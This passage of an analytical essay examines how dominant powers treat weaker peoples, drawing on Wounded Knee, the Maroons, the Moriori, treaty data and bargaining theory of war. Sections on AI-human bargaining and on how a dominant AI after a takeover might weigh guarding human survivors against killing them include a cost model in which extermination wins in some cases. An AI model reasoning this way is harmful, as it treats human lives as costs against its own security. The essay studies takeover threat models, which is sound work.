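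Then somebody fired. In Mooney's version, a soldier tried to lift a man's blanket, Yellow Bird threw a handful of dust into the air, and a young man drew a rifle and shot at the troops. Spotted Horse, a Lakota scout who said he had watched it, reported that the first shot killed an officer. Warren (2017), in *Was Wounded Knee a Battle for Religious Freedom?*, thinks a gun probably went off by accident and hurt nobody. Turning Hawk, who was not there, blamed a "crazy man". In most of these versions the shot came from the Lakota side, but they differ on whether anyone meant to start a fight.

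The soldiers answered with a volley at a few yards' range, which by Mooney's estimate killed nearly half of the men. The Hotchkiss guns fired nearly fifty shells a minute into the camp, where women and children had been standing in front of the tents. Troops then chased the survivors, and a burial party later found the bodies of women and children scattered over two miles. American Horse, who had not seen the killings but had pieced together what happened afterwards, told Morgan that soldiers killed small boys who left their hiding places after a call went out that it was safe to come forward. Mooney thought the first volley was justified, but even he called the pursuit a massacre.

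Counts of the Lakota dead vary widely.

| Who gave the figure | Lakota killed | Details |
|---|---|---|
| The army's adjutant-general | 128 | Also listed 33 wounded |
| Commissioner Morgan | 146 | The same as the number buried in the mass grave |
| General Miles | About 200 | From his final report |
| General Colby, Nebraska state troops | About 220 | About 100 men and more than 120 women and children |
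| Captain Burns | 246 | Bodies counted on the field |
| Mooney | Nearly 300 | Includes later deaths from wounds and exposure |

The lower figures are almost certainly too low, because relatives carried away some of the dead before the burial party arrived three days later, and many of the wounded died afterwards. The Seventh Cavalry lost 25 men, according to McDermott, while the adjutant-general gave a total of 31 soldiers killed. Some may have died from friendly fire, since troops surrounded the camp.

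It is unclear how well armed the Lakota still were. Mooney writes in his main account that many of the men had no guns, though nearly all had revolvers and knives, but according to the notes to his map of the site, they were hiding Winchester rifles under their blankets. Either way, they were outnumbered more than four to one and faced artillery, so their remaining weapons gave them very little capacity to resist as a group, though they could still kill a soldier standing ten yards away.

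This made the last stage of the disarmament the most dangerous. While the Lakota were travelling with Sumner, a hidden rifle was not much of a problem. Once Forsyth demanded every gun, each one he failed to find looked like evidence of a planned attack. The Lakota were about to lose their only means of defence while cannon pointed at their families, and they already expected the worst because of rumours. Searching people by hand also forced both sides close together, so a single shot could set off general firing before any officer could stop it. Hurst had avoided most of these dangers by bringing no troops, giving people a night to decide and accepting the guns they handed over.

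The killing also undid the surrenders at Pine Ridge. Thousands of Lakota camped near the agency heard the guns, and wounded women soon arrived and told them what had happened. They reasonably concluded that the army meant to disarm and kill them too. Nearly 4,000 people left, and some of the men attacked the agency and fought the cavalry over the next few days. The night before the search, Miles had telegraphed that everything looked favourable, but now he had a real war to deal with. doc.surf's *ghost dance war* dates the war's end to 15 January 1891, when Kicking Bear met American officials.

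### Why did the government send an army?

Some officials clearly feared a revolt. The evidence available to them included Short Bull's sermon, the bulletproof shirts, the guns aimed at Gallagher and Selwyn's prediction that war would break out in the spring. In November, McLaughlin reported that, according to Sitting Bull, the Lakota had hidden 1,500 weapons for an uprising. Estreicher calls this report a lie because no evidence supports it, though McLaughlin could have been repeating a rumour. Nearly all of the officials' evidence concerns what the Lakota said or believed. The Lakota killed only one noncombatant during the entire campaign, a herder who died near Pine Ridge after Wounded Knee.

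Many officials doubted the danger at the time, including the agents in June and Miles in October. John Mayhugh, a census agent who knew the movement in Nevada, wrote in the *New York Times* on 30 November that the dance would die away if the government left people alone. The agent at the Crow Creek and Lower Brulé agency reported in November that his police were sufficient. Commissioner Morgan later listed twelve causes of the trouble, with the messiah eleventh and the sudden arrival of troops last.

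Mooney blames broken promises and bad appointments. When the party in power changed in the 1880s, the government replaced more than 50 of its 58 agents, many with men who had no experience. Valentine McGillycuddy, who had run Pine Ridge from 1879 to 1886, boasted that he had never had a soldier on the reservation. He had an obvious interest in making his successors look bad, but a comparison of the agencies partly supports him. Nearly every tribe from the Missouri to the Sierras took up the dance, and only among the Lakota did it end in fighting. But experience did not guarantee safety, since McLaughlin had plenty of it and his attempt to arrest Sitting Bull ended in a gunfight.

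The army may have had its own interests. In December, Miles sent telegrams blaming the trouble on hunger and on Congress's failure to keep its promises, and asking for the army to govern the Lakota and other tribes he thought dangerous. But he had been slower than Royer to see a need for troops, and he later insisted that the civil agents had asked for them first. *Legitimation, state repression, and the Sioux massacre at wounded knee*, a study of the officials' correspondence, also puts more of the blame on civilians. It finds that the Indian Office and federal politicians set aside reassuring reports from army officers and emphasized the threat.

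Warren argues that the immediate cause was the government's attempt to ban a religion. Since 1883 it had forbidden most Indian dances as part of its effort to turn people into Protestant farmers, and he thinks most officials knew the dancers were peaceful. The Rosebud agent, for example, stated that the dancers carried no arms and planned no violence, but he forbade the dance because it affected their minds and bodies and drew them away from home. Warren also points out that Wovoka told people to farm, take paid work and send their children to school, much as the government did.

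Estreicher goes further and argues that officials used the fear of revolt as a pretext for enforcing orthodox Christianity. He notes that McLaughlin could simply have cited the ban on dances but instead wrote about a planned uprising, which suggests to him that McLaughlin knew the charge was false. This inference is weak, since someone who sincerely feared an uprising would also have written about it. Estreicher's other evidence includes a missionary newspaper whose editors wanted to suppress dances as "breeders of riot and rebellion". They offered no proof of any plot, but they may have believed what they wrote.

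The ban on religion explains why agents kept trying to stop a peaceful dance, but it had been in place for seven years without an army to enforce it. The troops came partly because an inexperienced agent was afraid and his superiors believed him over officials who knew the Lakota better. Hunger made his fear more plausible, because officials knew the Lakota had good reason to be angry.

### Were the controls tighter afterwards?

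For a few months, the army controlled the Lakota more tightly. It had taken over their agencies at the start of the campaign, and the agents had to follow its officers' orders. It held 227 people, mostly from Sitting Bull's band, at Fort Sully until the trouble was over, and it imprisoned Short Bull and other leaders. The Lakota gave up their arms again when they surrendered in January.

Canadian officials had used the fighting of 1885 to introduce passes. The written rules on American reservations had less room to become stricter, because agents had already required travel permits, limited ammunition and banned dances for years. But everyone on the reservations now knew the government might enforce its rules with an army.

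Meanwhile, the food supply improved. In late 1890 the Secretary of the Interior ordered agents to issue full rations, and in January Congress voted $100,000 for more beef and funded several promises it had ignored. According to Mooney, the fighting cost the government and private citizens about $1.2 million in one month.

McGillycuddy opposed any further attempt to disarm the Lakota. He predicted that friendly people would hand over their guns while dangerous ones kept them, and said he would rather be responsible for 10,000 armed Sioux than 10,000 unarmed ones. The government kept threatening force against the Ghost Dance. According to Warren, people in South Dakota soon began to dance again in secret, and some took the army's violence as proof that the messiah was real, because they could see no other reason for the government to try so hard to stop them from praying to him.

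## When does a dominant power restrict a weaker people, and when does it destroy it?

The fighting on the Lakota reservations cost many times more than the extra beef that Congress then approved, and earlier spending on food might have prevented much of the trouble. Political scientists see the same puzzle in almost every war. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so some settlement should nearly always leave each side better off than a fight would.

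Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main reasons why sensible leaders might still fail to reach a bargain that avoids war. Each side may know things about its own strength or determination that the other does not, and have reasons to lie about them. Or the two sides may agree about the facts, but one would have a reason to break the bargain later, so the other cannot believe its promises. This second reason, called a commitment problem, matters a great deal for a people that has lost a war, because the victor can already see that they are weak and worries mostly about what they might become.

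### Promises and growing strength

Suppose the smiths in the conquered valley promise never to cast another cannon, and mean it. In twenty years the valley may have twice as many people, and the emperor may need his soldiers on another frontier. The valley's leaders could then demand lower taxes and their own courts, and the emperor would have to grant some of this because putting down a revolt would be much harder than it is today. Today's smiths cannot bind those future leaders, so the emperor has a reason to act now. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both sides might prefer a guarantee of restraint to a war, but both know it would be worthless once the rising side was strong enough to ignore it.

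In Fearon's model of preventive war, the declining side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept after its rival had grown stronger. It does not expect an attack, and the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly. Neither side has to be lying or unusually greedy for war to start.

This fits Dewdney's fear of a united Cree people quite well. He could have believed Big Bear's assurances of peace and still worried that Ottawa would struggle to refuse the Cree new treaties. A dominant AI might reason similarly about a rival AI that would never attack it but could claim a large share of the world's resources.

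*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows how large an expected shift in power has to be before the stronger side attacks. Suppose a war would destroy a fraction *d* of everything at stake, and the weaker side's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. A patient stronger side will attack now if Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. The rise would have to exceed 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, but just over 5 points would be enough if it would destroy a twentieth.

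Disarming a people makes them less dangerous, but it also means the dominant power would lose less in a war against them, so a smaller sign of recovery could provoke it to attack.

The historical evidence for preventive war is mixed. In Fearon's example, Germany's leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but such a promise would have been plainly unenforceable and so not worth making. Fearon thinks the fear of Russia's growth made Germany more willing to risk a war but did not cause one by itself.

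Preventive action can also stop well short of killing a population. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Dewdney's confiscation of Cree guns likewise removed the means of fighting. But a people that survives such an attack may soon rebuild what it lost, and the dominant power can then either keep restricting the survivors or kill them.

### Why a weaker people might refuse to disarm

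A people that frightens its rulers could give up whatever might make it strong. Fearon points out that a rising state can gain from doing this because it may avoid an attack. But the rulers can't make believable promises either, and each concession puts them in a better position to demand another.

In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands that belonged to Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared Stalin would use the islands to press them for more, and a destructive war followed. The Lakota had at least as much reason for distrust after losing land in one agreement after another. A man at Wounded Knee with a rifle under his blanket could reasonably doubt that the government would treat him better once he gave up the rifle.

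The risk of war also depends on the size of each concession. Powell describes a model, also by Fearon, in which land is a source of military power and one side keeps demanding more of it. If each transfer changes the balance of power only slightly, the two sides never fight. Each demand leaves the other side just willing to give in, so it can lose a great deal without ever preferring war. War becomes possible when a single concession changes the balance sharply, as giving up a mountain pass might. An order to surrender every gun in one morning demands a concession of that kind.

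### Inspection in place of trust

Inspections can make a dominant power less dependent on whether a weaker people's promises are sincere. If the emperor's officers visit the valley's workshops every month, he can wait and act only if somebody builds a cannon foundry. Without inspections, he has to either trust the smiths or attack them before he knows what they will do.

Inspection works only if the officers discover a foundry while the emperor can still stop it. Suppose each monthly visit has a 10 percent chance of finding one. If the smiths need two years to make enough cannon to matter, the officers have a 92 percent chance of finding the foundry in time. If they need only six months, the chance is 47 percent. Inspection is most useful against weapons that take a long time to build and are hard to hide. It does little about a people that grows stronger by having children and getting richer,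 because the officers would see this happening but it would break no promise.

Accepting inspection is itself a concession, because an officer who knows where every forge is can have them all destroyed in a day. People are more likely to accept it if passing earns them better treatment than failing. The File Hills bands, which officials labelled disloyal to set an example, would have had little reason to cooperate with an inspector.

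### Bargaining between AI and humans

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining theory of war to AIs that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He argues that war would be unusually likely, for three reasons.

Humans and AIs might go to war because they disagree about who would win. AI capabilities are hard to measure, there has never been such a war, and many people may assume that AIs will always be docile. War could also start because AIs could become more powerful very quickly, through larger training runs, sudden new abilities or self-improvement. Humans would then have a reason to strike before their relative power declined further, and the AIs might strike first because they expected this.

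His third reason is that AIs may have less cause to limit how they fight a war. Armies often spare cities and civilians partly because the enemy could attack their own in return, and AIs may have neither. Goldstein suggests reducing these dangers by measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, trading with AIs and perhaps giving them a territory such as Antarctica, so that both sides have a border to respect.

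After an AI takeover, the AI would be dominant, and humans would be the side that might grow stronger by building a rival AI. The AI might also understand people much better than they understood it, which would make a war caused by its misjudgement less likely. The imbalance would be worse for humans, because they could threaten very little in return if the AI mistreated them.

Goldstein limits his argument to AIs about as powerful as humanity, and says that such models don't apply to people stepping on anthills. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong page objects that ants trying to survive alongside people have much bigger worries than how to strike a deal with them. That is a good objection to relying on treaties with a superintelligence. But a very powerful AI would still have to decide what to do about the human survivors, and it could compare what it would take to guard them with what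 it would take to kill them, even if it never negotiated.

### Guarding a people or killing it

Powell describes a second cause of war, which does not require a shift in the balance of power. A country may be able to deter an enemy for ever but find this so expensive that it prefers to fight once and end the danger. President Dwight Eisenhower expressed this worry in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but that if the cost continued indefinitely it "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He wondered whether the country might then have a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment it could choose.

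The United States did not attack, so Eisenhower's letter shows only that a leader took the argument seriously. He was also thinking about a powerful state, whereas a dominant power usually finds a weaker people much easier to guard but also much easier to kill.

Governments also consider what the people are worth to them alive. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *Strategic Mass Killings*, built a model of when a government would kill large numbers of people. They predicted that this would be most likely under four conditions:

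- The country earns a lot from natural resources.
- Its population is polarized, which roughly means divided into large opposing groups.
- Its institutions limit how the groups can share the income from resources.
- Labour is not very productive.

Tests of the model on data about countries and ethnic groups supported the predicted role of oil, gas, diamonds and other main factors.

A likely explanation is that a government can sell oil or diamonds with fairly few workers, so the rest of the population adds little to its income and may demand a share of it. Where wealth comes mostly from people's work, killing them destroys much of that wealth. Statistics like these cannot show what any particular government was thinking, and they point to a motive closer to greed than to fear, but they do suggest that a people's usefulness can affect whether it survives.

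Usefulness may also make restriction more expensive, as it would have for the British Columbia canneries that needed workers who could travel.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A small model, invented as an illustration, shows how these considerations fit together. It uses six quantities:

- *V* is what the people are worth to the dominant power alive.
- *E* is what it would cost the power to kill them, including its own losses.
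- *L* is what the power would lose in a serious revolt.
- *k* is the chance of such a revolt if there were no restrictions.
- *r* is the amount of restriction.
- *c* is the cost of each unit of restriction.

Each unit of restriction divides the danger by *e*, which is about 2.7, so the expected loss from revolt is *kLe*^(−*r*). The full cost of keeping the people is *cr* + *kLe*^(−*r*).

Stricter rules raise the first part of this cost and lower the second. The total is smallest when one more unit of restriction would cost as much as it saved, which happens when *kLe*^(−*r*) equals *c*. The best level of restriction is then *r* = ln(*kL*/*c*), and the total cost is *c*(1 + ln(*kL*/*c*)). (If *kL* is less than *c*, the power imposes no restrictions.) If the power killed the people, it would incur *E* and lose *V*, so it keeps them if *V* + *E* is at least the cost of keeping them.

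In the cases below, *L* is 1,000 and *V* is 2.

| Case | *k* | *c* | *E* | Best *r* | Cost of keeping them | *V* + *E* | What the power does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly quiet people | 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 | Keeps them |
| More dangerous people | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 4 | Destroys them |
| Dangerous people who are hard to kill | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 7 | Keeps them |
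| Dangerous people who are cheap to control | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 6.9 | 0.8 | 4 | Keeps them |

The first two cases differ only in the chance of revolt. With these numbers, the power switches from keeping the people to destroying them when that chance reaches about 2 percent.

In the third case, the people could inflict heavy losses on anyone who tried to kill them. This saves them as long as the chance of revolt stays below about 40 percent, but they live under twice as much restriction as the quiet people. When *c* is 1, each extra unit of *E* offsets a roughly 2.7-fold rise in the chance of revolt. Weapons that tripled the chance of revolt but added only half a unit to *E* would make the people less likely to survive.

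Making control easier has a larger effect. In the fourth case, the people are no harder to kill than in the first two, but the power keeps them because guarding them takes few resources. It also restricts them most, since each restriction removes more of the danger for the same effort. Even if a revolt were certain without restrictions, the power would lose only about 1.0 by keeping the people. A more dangerous people would therefore still survive, but with less freedom.

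None of this protects a people whose land the power wants empty. If *V* were −2, *V* + *E* would be zero in the fourth case, and the power would kill them even though they were easy to control.

Time also matters, as Eisenhower saw. In the first case, the power loses 3.3 by guarding the people and gains only 2 from them, a net loss of 1.3. If that loss recurred every year while the loss from killing them, *E*, came only once, killing them would be the smaller loss after two years. A patient power would therefore destroy even the quiet people. In the fourth case, the power gains more from the people than it loses by guarding them, so it would have no reason to change its decision.

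### Mistakes, anger and morals

The power can act only on its estimate of the chance of revolt. If the true chance is 1 percent and its officials report 10 percent, it destroys a people it would otherwise have only restricted. An agent as frightened as Royer at Pine Ridge could exaggerate the risk that much.

The people can try to correct the mistake, but they want to seem both unlikely to revolt and hard to kill, and these aims conflict. Fearon suggests that a small nation may fight a war it expects to lose in order to become known as hard to subjugate. Fighting such a war could make its people seem harder to kill, but it could also convince others that another revolt is likely.

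A weaker people can't use a secret store of rifles to deter an attack unless the dominant power knows about the rifles, and once it knows, it may seize them. Japan faced a similar problem before it went to war with Russia in 1904. The Russians were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at about even. Fearon argues that Japan could not have corrected the Russians without revealing how it planned to fight.

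Restriction can also make people angry, as Dewdney learned when hungry Cree broke into government storehouses. Suppose this anger makes each unit of restriction half as effective, so that the danger falls by *e*^(−*r*/2). The cost of keeping even the quiet people rises from 3.3 to 5.2, and the power destroys them. A power that didn't understand this effect might respond to each protest with stricter rules and provoke the revolt it feared. If it did understand, it might look for gentler restrictions or spend some of the money on food.

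Because *V* measures only what the people are worth to the power that rules them, the model can't be used to judge whether killing them would be right. A government that refused to commit mass murder would act as though *E* were unlimited and keep the people alive however dangerous they seemed. Its principles might still allow severe restrictions. A government that also refused to starve or imprison innocent people would have to accept more risk or find other ways to reduce it.

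### Who pays for the decision?

The model treats the power as a single decision-maker that suffers all of its own losses. But as Fearon notes, leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer for it. He sets this cause of war aside in his article but thinks it is very important in practice.

Powell shows how such leaders can prefer a war that is bad for their own country. In an invented example, the ruling faction gets 80 percent of the country's wealth while it holds office and 20 percent if it loses it. In peacetime it has an even chance of staying in office, so it expects half of the wealth. A victorious war would raise its chance of staying to 90 percent, and its expected share to 74 percent. If victory were certain but the war destroyed a fifth of everything, the faction would still expect about 59 percent of the original amount, so it would rather fight than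 accept a settlement in which the other side gave up everything.

A weaker people cannot protect itself from such a faction by surrendering, because the faction wants the war itself. The smiths faced a similar problem with the governor who wanted the valley's timber.

### Bounded and total loss

In the model, the power loses 1,000 if a revolt succeeds, which is a large loss but not a total one. The losses that Canada and the United States feared on the Plains were also limited. A revolt could have killed settlers and soldiers, delayed settlement and cost a great deal of money, but it would not have ended either country. A government that can survive a revolt can also punish it afterwards, which gives both sides a reason to keep the peace.

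In many repeated dealings, people can cooperate by returning good treatment for good and bad for bad. Fearon uses two gunslingers to explain why this fails when the loss would be total. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. The prospect of later punishment will not protect them, however long they expect to live as neighbours, because a dead man cannot retaliate.

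A rival superintelligence might threaten a dominant AI with this kind of loss. The model can represent this by raising *L* from 1,000 to a billion. The people can still survive if the cost of control is low. In the fourth case, the best level of restriction rises from 6.9 to 20.7, but the cost of keeping the people rises only from 0.8 to 2.2, still below 4.

But this assumes that more restriction can always reduce the danger further. Suppose even the strictest rules left a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything. The expected loss from that chance alone would be 1,000, far more than the 4 that the power would give up by killing the people.

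An attempt to kill everyone could also provoke the disaster it was meant to prevent, for example if some survivors escaped and activated a hidden weapon. If the chance of that disaster were 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be at least 10,000, and keeping the people alive would be safer. When a loss would be total, the costs of guards and weapons hardly matter, and the power's choice depends on which course is less likely to end in disaster.

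## Has the ability to fight back protected weaker peoples or endangered them?

Weapons can save a people by deterring attackers, or doom it by making it look like a threat. Both have happened. The Lakota beat the United States Army in the 1860s but lost most of what they had won within nine years. In Jamaica, a few hundred people who had escaped slavery fought the British to a standstill and kept their freedom for much longer. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands had given up killing, and invaders massacred and enslaved them.

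### The treaty Red Cloud won

In 1866 the U.S. Army was building forts along the Bozeman Trail, a road to the Montana goldfields that ran through Lakota hunting grounds in the Powder River country. Red Cloud and his Cheyenne and Arapaho allies raided the wagon trains and harassed the garrisons. That December they lured a party out of one of the forts and killed all 81 men. The Lakota had few guns, but on horseback they could gather, strike and scatter before soldiers could use their greater firepower. According to Teaching American History's *Are Treaties Perpetual?*, the treaty that followed reflected the strong position of Red Cloud and his allies.

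The government sent commissioners to Fort Laramie in the spring of 1868. According to Salem Press, twenty-five Brulé Lakota leaders signed in April and thirty Oglala leaders a month later, but Red Cloud stayed away, and without him the commission would have failed. He held out until he heard that the government would close the road and give up its forts.

Teaching American History's *Fort Laramie Treaty* lists both of those promises among the terms. The Lakota also kept all of present-day South Dakota west of the Missouri River, including the Black Hills. According to EBSCO's *Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868*, the treaty also made the Powder River country "unceded Indian territory", which whites could not enter without permission. In return, the Lakota gave up the right to live outside the reservation, promised to stop attacking settlers, and dropped their opposition to railways that did not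 cross their land.

Under the 1868 Fort Laramie Treaty, much of which the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), no later sale of reservation land would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it. This was a sensible attempt to solve a commitment problem, because it would stop the government from finding a few pliable chiefs to sign for everyone, but only the United States could enforce it.

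At the height of their power, the Lakota also accepted clauses that depended on things likely to run out. The government promised food for only four years, and the Lakota could hunt outside the reservation only while there were enough buffalo "to justify the chase", so the terms would get worse as the herds shrank.

It is hard to know how much of the treaty the Lakota won by fighting. By 1868 the transcontinental railway was about to give travellers a better route to Montana, so the government had little reason to fight for the road. Reformers were also blaming the government for the violence and calling for a negotiated peace. The Shoshone, who had been loyal to the United States, got a treaty that summer with the same solemn pledge to keep outsiders off their land, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Shoshone Tribe v. United States* (1937). The Lakota's clearest gain from the fighting was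 the closing of the road and its forts.

The pledge to the Shoshone did not last much longer, despite their loyalty. In 1878 the army settled the Northern Arapaho, former allies of the Sioux, on the Shoshone reservation, and the Arapaho never left.

### A victory that led to conquest

The Lakota and Cheyenne defeated George Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, killing him and more than 200 of his men. The United States had responded to its defeat in 1866 by making peace, but this time it sent more soldiers and took the Black Hills.

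Ten years later, thousands of Lakota were living near the agencies and eating government food, and railways could bring troops closer to them. The army had started to tighten its control before the war began. *Fort Robinson Outpost on the Plains* (Grange, 1958) describes an expedition of 949 men that set out in March 1874 to occupy the Red Cloud Agency. General Philip Sheridan hoped the force was large enough to intimidate the people there.

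In the summer of 1874, an expedition under Custer reported gold in the Black Hills. Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* explains that the army at first tried to keep miners out, but as their numbers grew it went to war with the Lakota instead. The government had also tried to buy the hills in 1875, but the Lakota refused. So the victory at the Little Bighorn probably did not cause the loss of the Black Hills, though it made the government angrier and less patient.

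After the battle the army took over the agencies, because officers suspected that people there were sending supplies and reinforcements to the fighters. History Nebraska's *Crazy Horse Surrender Ledger Foreward* notes that the army also made accurate records of who lived there. Soldiers then confiscated guns and horses. *Time* puts the number of ponies at 8,567. Sitting Bull's followers were out of reach, so the army took most of the ponies from people at the agencies, many of whom had not fought.

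In September a commission led by George Manypenny arrived with the finished text of the agreement that exchanged the Black Hills for rations. The commissioners told the Lakota that the government no longer owed them food, which was true because its four-year obligation had ended. They showed the text only to chiefs and other leading men. About 10 percent of the adult men signed it, but Congress still ratified it.

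The treaty promise Red Cloud had won failed to protect the Lakota when they were weak, but it gave their descendants a strong legal claim a century later. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Congress had taken the Black Hills and owed the Lakota their 1877 value of $17.1 million, with interest. The Lakota want the land and have refused the money, which has grown to more than $2 billion, according to Teaching American History.

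### Jamaica's Maroons

Maroons were people who had escaped slavery, and their descendants. When England took Jamaica from Spain in 1655, some of the people the Spanish had enslaved fled to the mountains, and runaways from English plantations later joined them. By the 1730s two main groups were at war with the colony. Cudjoe led the Leeward Maroons in the west, where a few marksmen in the steep limestone hills could hold a path against a column of soldiers. The Windward Maroons lived in the Blue Mountains in the east.

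They were never numerous, and a count in 1749 found fewer than 700 people in all their towns. But planters were afraid to settle near them, and enslaved people on the island knew they had somewhere to run. The colony spent heavily on expeditions that seldom caught them.

In March 1739 Cudjoe made a treaty with Colonel John Guthrie. It recognized the freedom of Cudjoe's people and gave them 1,500 acres. They could hunt away from the plantations and sell their crops, and Cudjoe could judge any crime that did not carry the death penalty. The Windward Maroons accepted similar terms within about a year.

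The colony also benefited from the treaty. The Maroons promised to return future runaways for payment, help put down revolts and keep roads open to their towns, so a community that had been a refuge from slavery now helped enforce it. Two white men would live among them, which gave the governor a simple way to inspect them. In 1760 Maroons fought against Tacky's Revolt, a large rising of enslaved people, and one of them shot Tacky. The Maroons' skill at fighting was now useful to their former enemy, which probably helped the treaty last.

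Peace with Trelawny Town, Cudjoe's old settlement, broke down in 1795. Magistrates in Montego Bay had two of its men flogged for stealing pigs, and the man who flogged them was a runaway whom the Maroons had captured and handed back. The townspeople also wanted more land and the return of a white superintendent they liked.

A calmer governor might have settled this, but Lord Balcarres feared that Jamaica would follow nearby Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, where the enslaved people had freed themselves. He declared martial law. When some of the Maroons came to submit, he put them in irons, and the rest burned their own town and retreated into the hills.

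A few hundred Maroon fighters held out for months against several thousand soldiers and militia. Balcarres imported about a hundred tracking dogs from Cuba. Before anyone used them, General George Walpole offered the Maroons terms and promised that the government would not send them off the island. They agreed in late December, but Balcarres gave them only until 1 January to surrender, and most came in later. He and the colonial assembly used the delay to justify breaking Walpole's promise. In June 1796 ships took 500 to 600 Maroons to Nova Scotia, and most moved on to Sierra Leone in 1800. Walpole was so angry that he refused a sword the assembly had voted to give him.

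The treaty had protected Trelawny Town for 57 years. Its people still knew how to fight when they lost that protection, so a slow decline in their ability to fight cannot explain the loss. Events in Haiti had made them look more dangerous, and they came out of their defences in the hills with only a general's word that the government would treat them fairly. The people of Accompong, a neighbouring Maroon town under the same treaty, sided with the government and kept their land, where their descendants still live.

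### The Moriori

The Moriori settled the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, some five hundred years ago. According to their tradition, an ancestor named Nunuku-whenua forbade killing after a period of feuds. Men could still settle quarrels by fighting with poles, but had to stop at first blood. The rule seems to have worked well for centuries on small islands that nobody else visited.

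In 1835 about 900 Māori of the Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama tribes arrived in the Chathams on a European ship from the area of present-day Wellington. Wars fought with muskets had made New Zealand dangerous for them. They had heard that the islands were full of food, and that the people there had no weapons and did not know how to fight.

The Moriori took care of the new arrivals, many of whom were ill from the voyage. When the newcomers began to claim the land, Moriori men met in council for several days. Younger men wanted to resist, and the Moriori outnumbered the invaders nearly two to one. The elders replied that Nunuku's law was a moral rule and could not be set aside just because it had become dangerous to follow. The council decided to offer peace and a share of what the islands produced. By some accounts the Māori took the meeting for a council of war, as it would have been in their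 own society, and attacked before they heard the offer.

The invaders killed between 200 and 300 Moriori and enslaved the others. According to a list the Moriori elders later made, there were about 1,660 Moriori in 1835. By 1862 there were 101. Most of the deaths came after the first attack. Disease killed many people, and the elders attributed many deaths to despair. Slavery ended in 1863, but in 1870 a New Zealand court awarded the Moriori less than 3 percent of their own islands, mainly because the invaders held the rest by conquest.

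The Moriori were harmless, but the invaders were not convinced of it. Their harmlessness may also have helped attract the invaders, who had chosen islands whose people could not defend them. It is unclear whether fighting would have gone better. The Moriori outnumbered the invaders but had no guns and no experience of war. They might have lost even more people in the first weeks, or made the invaders settle for part of the land.

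### Comparing nearly 600 treaties

A few dramatic cases are a poor basis for a general rule. In *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians* (2012), the political scientist Arthur Spirling looked for a broader pattern in the agreements that the United States made with Native nations between 1784 and 1911. He wanted to know whether the terms changed after 1871, when Congress took away the president's power to make treaties with these nations.

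Spirling converted nearly 600 documents into machine-readable text and measured how similar each was to the others. He then looked for the single scale that best captured their differences. The calculation doesn't identify what the scale means, so he interpreted it using the documents' wording and well-known historical examples. Mild agreements were at one end, and harsh ones that took a great deal of land and resources were at the other. Each document's position on the scale was its score, so he could track the average over time.

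Terms did not change much when treaty-making ended in 1871. Spirling's later summary, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014), places the important change in the 1820s, when treaties began to demand more from nations that were growing weaker relative to the United States. He concludes that when one side is overwhelmingly powerful, the rules for making agreements do little for the other. *Reservations and Federal Power* similarly attributes the end of treaty-making to the federal government's increased relative power.

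American officials had been much more careful when the United States was weak. In its first years the country had little money and hardly any army, and Native nations could still ally with European powers. Commonplace's *Indian Treaties Redux* notes that the Iroquois had earlier been strong enough to press their own interests in treaties with the colonies. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that the country found an Indian war "too serious a thing to risk" for the sake of a few intruders, and he preferred to send soldiers against the intruders.

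Even so, a government that feared war with a Native nation could not always keep settlers off the land it had promised that nation. Crepelle (2025), in *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*, describes how George Washington had General Josiah Harmar evict settlers from land that treaties had guaranteed to Native nations, but more settlers kept coming.

Spirling's result is good evidence that terms got worse as American power grew, but power here includes much more than the ability to win battles. After the War of 1812, Native nations could no longer count on British help. In 1823 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that they could sell their land only to the federal government. The settler population was growing quickly, and a nation was more likely to give up land once even a few settlers lived nearby. A countrywide trend also cannot show whether a well-armed nation got better terms than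 a weak neighbour in the same decade.

The terms written into treaties could also be much better than what Native nations actually got. In 1851 more than a hundred Native nations in California signed 18 treaties that would have left them about 8.5 million acres. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost the land without payment. Spirling's data include rejected treaties, so an agreement could count towards his measure of treaty terms even if the United States never honoured it.

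### A contrary result from Canada

*The Determinants and Impacts of Historical Treaty-Making in Canada* (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones, 2023) compares the bargaining power Indigenous nations should have had with how positive or negative the language of their treaties was. Rugged country, for example, would have made a nation harder to coerce, and a gradual loss of the bison would have given it more time to find other food. The nations in the strongest position had the treaties with the least positive language, the opposite of what we would expect if strength led to better terms.

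One possible reason for this is that nations in rugged country were less likely to sign a treaty at all, so those that did may have been in unusual trouble. Another is that a treaty's tone is a crude guide to its value, because a friendly text can still give away an enormous territory. The economists found mixed results for particular promises, such as hunting rights or farmland. Still, their study compares nations with one another, so it is more direct evidence than Spirling's trend on whether strength won better terms.

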